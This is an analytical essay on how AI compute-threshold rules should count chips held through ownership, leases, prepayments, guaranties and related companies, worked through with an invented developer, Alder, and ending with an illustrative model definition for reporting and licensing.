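Suppose an AI rule requires developers to report if they control more than 20,000 chips on 31 December. A developer with no chips has its lawyers set up a special-purpose company with independent shareholders. In September, the developer pays the company a nonrefundable $900 million, and the company buys 30,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each. The chips are installed by 1 October, but the developer may not use them until 2 January, when it can take them over for $1. The company earns only a fixed fee. If the rule counted only chips that the developer or its affiliates owned or could use on the reporting date, the developer would report none.

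Suppose another developer wants 30,000 chips from January and worries that supplies will run out. It pays an established cloud company a $90 million deposit, which the cloud company must return if it doesn't deliver. The cloud company buys the chips with its own money and rents them to other customers until January. If the developer pulls out, it loses the deposit and owes nothing more.

The reasoning in Canon's case comes down to three tests, which give these results:

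| Test | Canon | Special-purpose company | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a 20% fall in value? | Canon, about €1.06 billion | The developer, $180 million | Mainly the cloud company; the developer can lose at most $90 million |
| Does the interim owner have a purpose of its own? | No | No | Yes, it serves other customers |
| Was the first step necessary to the second? | Yes, within the chosen structure | Yes | Often, if chips are scarce |

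The necessity test is the least useful of the three for computing, and the other two distinguish between the examples much better. A deposit may be the only way to get scarce chips, so a regulator that relied on the necessity test alone would count almost every reservation.

Whether the special-purpose company rented out the chips would be especially revealing. At $1.80 an hour each, 30,000 chips could earn about $119 million between 1 October and 31 December, so a company with its own business would rent them out. If the special-purpose company left them idle, it would be acting much as the American complaint said MS Holding did, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it as holding the chips for the developer.

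Even so, merger law's answer doesn't automatically apply to compute thresholds. Canon broke EU law without having control because that law prohibits partial steps toward control. A rule that counts the chips a developer can use on one date has no such prohibition, and the first developer can't use its chips on 31 December. To count them, the regulator would need an anti-avoidance clause or wording that covers future access, such as "will provide" in the American export rule. Under a training threshold, the payment would only be evidence of a planned run, as it is for early notice under the EU AI Act.

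Full prepayment to an established cloud company is a harder case. The developer bears most of the risk, as Canon did, but the provider has its own business and may need the cash to buy the chips. The FTC staff's question helps here because it focuses on why the developer is waiting until January. If the cloud company can't get the machines running sooner, the delay has nothing to do with the report. If the machines are ready in October and the developer pays for them to sit unused until 2 January, avoiding the report is probably the reason. As with compute structuring, the developer's internal messages could settle the question, since letters, emails and drafts supplied much of the evidence against Canon.

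## One developer's compute counted under five rules

Alder is an invented developer, and the illustrative rule here requires a report from anyone with more than 100,000 chips. Alder owns 20,000 chips and leases 60,000. It has prepaid for another 50,000, which a cloud company will deliver next year. An unrelated company, Birch, leases 40,000 chips, and Alder guarantees half the rent on them and uses 10,000 of them. Depending on what the rule counts, Alder has as few as 20,000 chips or as many as 170,000.

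### The five totals

| What the rule counts | Calculation | Total | Must Alder report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 20,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Present use | 20,000 + 60,000 + 10,000 | 90,000 | No |
| Use plus prepaid capacity | 90,000 + 50,000 | 140,000 | Yes |
| The same, plus the guaranty in proportion | 140,000 + 10,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| The same, plus the guaranty in full | 140,000 + 30,000 | 170,000 | Yes |

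The prepayment takes Alder over the threshold. If the rule counted the guaranty but not the prepayment, Alder would have 120,000 chips under full counting and exactly 100,000 under proportional counting. In the proportional case, it would have to report only if the rule applied to developers with "100,000 or more" chips.

Alder uses 10,000 of Birch's 40,000 chips, and the present-use total already includes those 10,000. Adding all 40,000 would count those twice and give 180,000, more than the 170,000 chips in the whole example, including those on order. Full counting therefore adds only the 30,000 that Alder doesn't use. Proportional counting includes half of Birch's chips, or 20,000. The calculation treats the 10,000 in use as part of that half, so it adds only the other 10,000.

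A drafter could just as reasonably apply the one-half share only to the chips that Alder doesn't use. That would add 15,000 and bring the total to 155,000. The difference is larger if Alder uses more of Birch's chips. If it used 25,000 of them, the guaranty would add nothing under the method in the table but 7,500 under the alternative. The drafter would therefore have to specify which method applies.

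These totals measure computing capacity, not the number of operations used in training. If Alder's 90,000 chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 32 days. Alder would still have nothing to report under a present-use rule, so a capacity threshold can't replace a training threshold.

### Changing the facts

The next table shows the totals under each of three changes. In the takeover column, Birch has defaulted and Alder has taken over its lease, including the chips. The refund column assumes the rule ignores refundable prepayments. In the last column, Alder has split into two companies and the rule doesn't add their compute together.

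| What the rule counts | Original | Takeover | Refundable prepayment | Split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 and 0 |
| Present use | 90,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 and 40,000 |
| Use plus prepaid capacity | 140,000 | 170,000 | 90,000 | 75,000 and 65,000 |
| Guaranty in proportion | 150,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 and 75,000 |
| Guaranty in full | 170,000 | 170,000 | 120,000 | 75,000 and 95,000 |

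A right to take over the lease doesn't change Alder's present use while Birch pays its rent, because Alder can't yet use the other 30,000 chips. Once Alder takes over, its present use rises to 120,000, but the full count stays the same because it already included all of Birch's chips. Full counting would therefore have told the regulator about those chips before the default, but until the takeover it would have attributed 30,000 chips to Alder that only Birch could use. The effect of a takeover also depends on what the contract transfers. At Lake Mariner, Google would take over a building and its power supply but not the chips, so the takeover by itself would add no chips to Google's count.

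If the rule ignores refundable prepayments, Alder's total falls by 50,000 even though it expects the same chips on the same day. Developers sign both cancelable and non-cancelable contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Anthropic's confidential prospectus. But its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, are largely cancelable with 90 days' notice. A rule that ignored cancelable contracts would leave out the chips still to come from xAI, however likely Anthropic was to use them. The right to cancel shows who bears the risk, as in the Canon case, but it does not reliably predict what a developer will do when computing is scarce.

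Suppose the developer is split into two related companies. One takes the 20,000 owned chips and half of the leased ones. The other takes the remaining leased chips, the 10,000 at Birch and the guaranty, and they divide the prepaid chips equally. Neither company exceeds 100,000 under any of the five rules. Counting more kinds of contract therefore doesn't make up for failing to add related companies' totals together.

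Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, answer a similar objection to their spending threshold by pointing out that the law already has ways to deal with such splits. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, labour law sometimes treats several companies as one integrated employer, and banking rules test for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious because few companies work at the frontier of AI.

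This is convincing as long as the same people control both halves of Alder. It is less convincing if Alder gives the second company's shares to its own shareholders and they sell enough of them that nobody controls both companies. If the two companies no longer share chips or models, separate totals are correct. If they still train models together, the regulator needs a test based on cooperation instead of ownership.

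### Counting all the compute behind a model

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose treating several legal entities "in formal partnership" as a single developer, so that companies can't avoid a threshold by dividing a project between them.

Casper and colleagues' proposal covers the cost and compute of developing a model, not the number of chips a company holds. Its main principle is to count everything the developer spends "upstream" of the finished system, including preparing data and training any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from. Suppose Alder uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on its outputs. Casper and colleagues would count 1.1 × 10^26 operations for the smaller model, which is above the American training threshold. Counting only the smaller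 model's own training run would give less than a fifth of that.

Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of its teacher model, R1. DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling R1, which is more powerful. They support the European Commission's draft guidelines, which count teacher models, but the final guidelines let developers leave them out.

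Casper and colleagues would exclude open resources that the developer got for free, unless the developer had itself released them shortly before, for instance within the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave that model's compute out of the total. They would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify this in an itemised report that regulators can audit.

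Under these principles, computing on Alder's own chips, its leased chips and its 10,000 chips at Birch would count equally. The prepaid chips would add nothing until they were used for the model. The guaranty would add nothing unless it was part of a formal partnership with Birch. If the two companies agreed to develop a model together, any computing for that model on Birch's other 30,000 chips would count too.

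But Casper and colleagues don't define "formal partnership". A joint-development contract presumably qualifies. Two companies that pass unfinished models back and forth without an agreement probably don't, because the paper says its definition prevents companies from splitting development this way only if they have a formal agreement. It is unclear how a regulator should treat Google's overlapping roles in Anthropic's project at Hubbard.

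The paper doesn't mention leases, guaranties or prepayments either. This matters for its separate cost threshold, which would count a developer's purchases but not the cost of "procuring hardware". The chips Alder owns would have cost $600 million at $30,000 each, and the threshold would apparently ignore that purchase. The chips it leases cost about $946 million a year at $1.80 an hour. None of that rent counts if leasing chips is a way of procuring hardware, but all the rent for work on the model counts if leasing is a purchase of computing. Casper and colleagues say their principles don't address any specific law and leave concrete standards to later work.

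### Would lenders become developers?

Counting financial support could classify companies that train no models as AI developers. Suppose a bank lent the money for Alder's 60,000 leased chips and for another 50,000 elsewhere. If the rule counted lenders as it counts guarantors, the bank would be credited with 110,000 chips and would have to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly warns that thresholds based on a developer's size may cover established companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

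Chip makers could have even larger totals. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Backs $15B Financing For Anthropic-Linked Texas AI Campus* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has held talks with Nvidia about a $250 billion backstop for a campus in Ohio that could eventually draw 10 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about seven million H100s. Full counting would make Nvidia one of the world's largest AI developers on paper if it gave the guaranty.

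The best reply is to require Alder's report to name the bank and describe any rights the bank has over the chips, without counting the chips toward the bank's own total. The bank would count them only if it repossessed them and could decide who used them.

Disclosure would also prevent inflated totals. If the special-purpose company, Anthropic, Broadcom and Google each counted all of the roughly one million chips in Anthropic's $35 billion deal, a regulator adding up their reports would get about four million.

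Under full counting, giving each cluster its own identifier would correct a national estimate, because the regulator could add up clusters instead of companies. But each company's own total would still be too high, and Broadcom could exceed a limit because of chips it has no right to use.

### Costlier loans and informal promises

A guarantor might refuse to help if it didn't want the extra chips in its total, and the developer would then have to borrow on its own credit. Semafor's *View* reports that in the Anthropic deal, the $31 billion of debt that Broadcom guarantees will pay 4.75–5% interest, while lenders were discussing 8.75–9% for the remaining $4.6 billion, which depends on Anthropic's credit alone. Paying four percentage points more on the $31 billion would cost about $1.2 billion a year.

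The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports a smaller gap in data-centre financing. Projects with Google's backing borrow at a median of 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips. The two groups differ in other ways besides their guaranties, so Semafor's comparison within a single deal is better evidence.

The objection is serious if a higher total means that the guarantor needs a licence or has to give up chips. Such a rule would mostly hurt young developers without a credit rating, while companies like Google could still borrow in their own names. The objection is much weaker if the guarantor only has to file a report. No sensible backer would give up the fees, shares and chip sales that come with a large guaranty to avoid filing one. Disclosure without attribution burdens the guarantor even less, since the developer can list the guaranty in its own report.

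Counting guaranties could also lead backers to replace written promises with informal ones, as American banks did with their swaps. Semafor reports that some investors believe companies like Google and Microsoft are too committed to AI to walk away. If lenders relied on that belief, a developer could have strong support that did not appear in any contract.

AI lenders don't seem willing to rely on goodwill in place of a written guaranty yet. Anthropic's unguaranteed debt is much more expensive than guaranteed debt, even though Google is a large investor in the company and supplies its chips. Investors in swaps, by contrast, said their prices hardly changed when the guaranties disappeared. Lenders for the Texas campus reportedly insisted on a minimum guaranty, which also suggests they wouldn't have accepted goodwill instead. Dropping the written guaranty to avoid a compute rule would therefore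 be expensive.

A regulator can reduce the incentive further by requiring disclosure of all written promises of support, whatever the parties call them, and counting none of them toward anyone's total. An unwritten understanding could still go undisclosed, and so could a backer's later decision to help.

### What a disclosure rule could require

Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale lists its contracts by type, so investors can see each kind of obligation without relying on a single total. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the version of 2 November 2026 divides $895.4 billion of obligations into operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments. That total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic estimates it may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

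A compute regulator couldn't simply use the same table, because it lists money, not chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that the filing names four families of chips but doesn't give their shares or any figure in gigawatts. Sean notes that Alphabet's disclosures don't name the tenants or developers it supports. A regulator would need those names and the number of chips for each site.

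It would also need frequent updates. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google's guaranties had grown from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to $44 billion, so a yearly report could have missed most of the increase.

Large developers probably have the necessary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects them to track compute closely, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months before a large training run. It says the main difficulty is dividing that compute by use. A capacity report avoids this difficulty because it needs only the number of chips and their delivery dates. The regulator could check parts of the report against cloud companies' records.

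Reporting also burdens companies, and sending sensitive information to a regulator creates a security risk, as Casper and colleagues mention. A list of the largest clusters and their owners would interest thieves and foreign governments, which is a good reason to keep it confidential.

An overcount matters more when the duty is stricter. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to licences and constant inspections like those for nuclear power plants. An overcount would lead to an unnecessary report under a disclosure rule but could stop a project under a licensing rule. It therefore makes sense to count prepaid chips for reporting but to require a licence only for chips the developer can use now. Alder would report 140,000 chips this year and need a licence next year, when the prepaid chips arrived.

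### A model definition

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill:

> 1. A person's current capacity is the largest number of chips that the person could use at any one time during the quarter, whoever owns them. Chips reserved for a customer count only toward the customer's capacity. No person counts the same chip twice.
> 2. Reportable capacity is current capacity plus the chips that the person is entitled to use within the next 12 months under contracts it has not cancelled.
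> 3. Chips that a person may take over after another person's default count toward its reportable capacity once the default occurs, and toward its current capacity once it takes them over.
> 4. Companies under common control count as one person. If companies not under common control train a model together, with or without a written agreement, each also counts the chips that the others use for that model.
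> 5. A loan, guaranty or other promise of financial support does not add chips to anyone's capacity. A person that reports must list each such written promise it has given or received for chips or their premises, with the other party's name, the amount, and any right to use, sell or take over the chips.
> 6. A person must report if its reportable capacity is above 100,000 chips, and needs a licence if its current capacity is above 100,000.

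Under Clause 1, Alder has a current capacity of 90,000 chips and Birch has 30,000. The owners of the leased chips count none of them while the leases last. FERC treats power plants that a customer controls the same way. Using the highest figure in the quarter prevents a developer from staying below the limit by giving up its chips for one day. A real rule would also have to convert different chips to a common unit. Measured in TPP, for example, about 44,000 Nvidia B200s would match 100,000 H100s.

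Clause 2 brings Alder's reportable capacity to 140,000 chips, assuming the prepaid chips arrive within 12 months. It treats refundable, nonrefundable and unpaid reservations alike, because each gives the developer a right to the chips. One drawback is that a developer that reserved 50,000 chips from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel one order, would have to report all 100,000. The unused reservation would never count toward a licence, though.

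Under clause 3, a default by Birch would raise Alder's reportable capacity to 170,000, and the regulator would learn of the possible takeover before Alder could use the chips. Alder would need a licence only if it went ahead with the takeover, which would raise its current capacity to 120,000. A right to take over an empty building would add no capacity.

Clause 4 cancels the effect of splitting Alder into two companies under the same control. It also covers informal cooperation, which Casper and colleagues' definition leaves out. If Birch used 20,000 of its own chips to help train Alder's model, Alder's current capacity would rise to 110,000. Without a written agreement, the regulator would have to prove the cooperation from technical records or messages, and companies that only exchanged research might worry that the clause covered them. A real rule would need to define how much joint work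 counts as cooperation.

Clause 5 keeps banks and guarantors from being classed as developers while showing the regulator who might gain power over the chips. Because it covers any written promise of financial support, a backer couldn't avoid being listed by replacing a guaranty of the rent with a promise to keep the tenant solvent. A developer below the reporting limit wouldn't have to list anything, so the regulator could still miss a backer that supported many small developers.

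Clause 6 would normally give Alder time to apply for a licence before its new chips arrived. A developer that rented 110,000 chips at short notice would not have that time, and would need the licence before using more than 100,000 of them.
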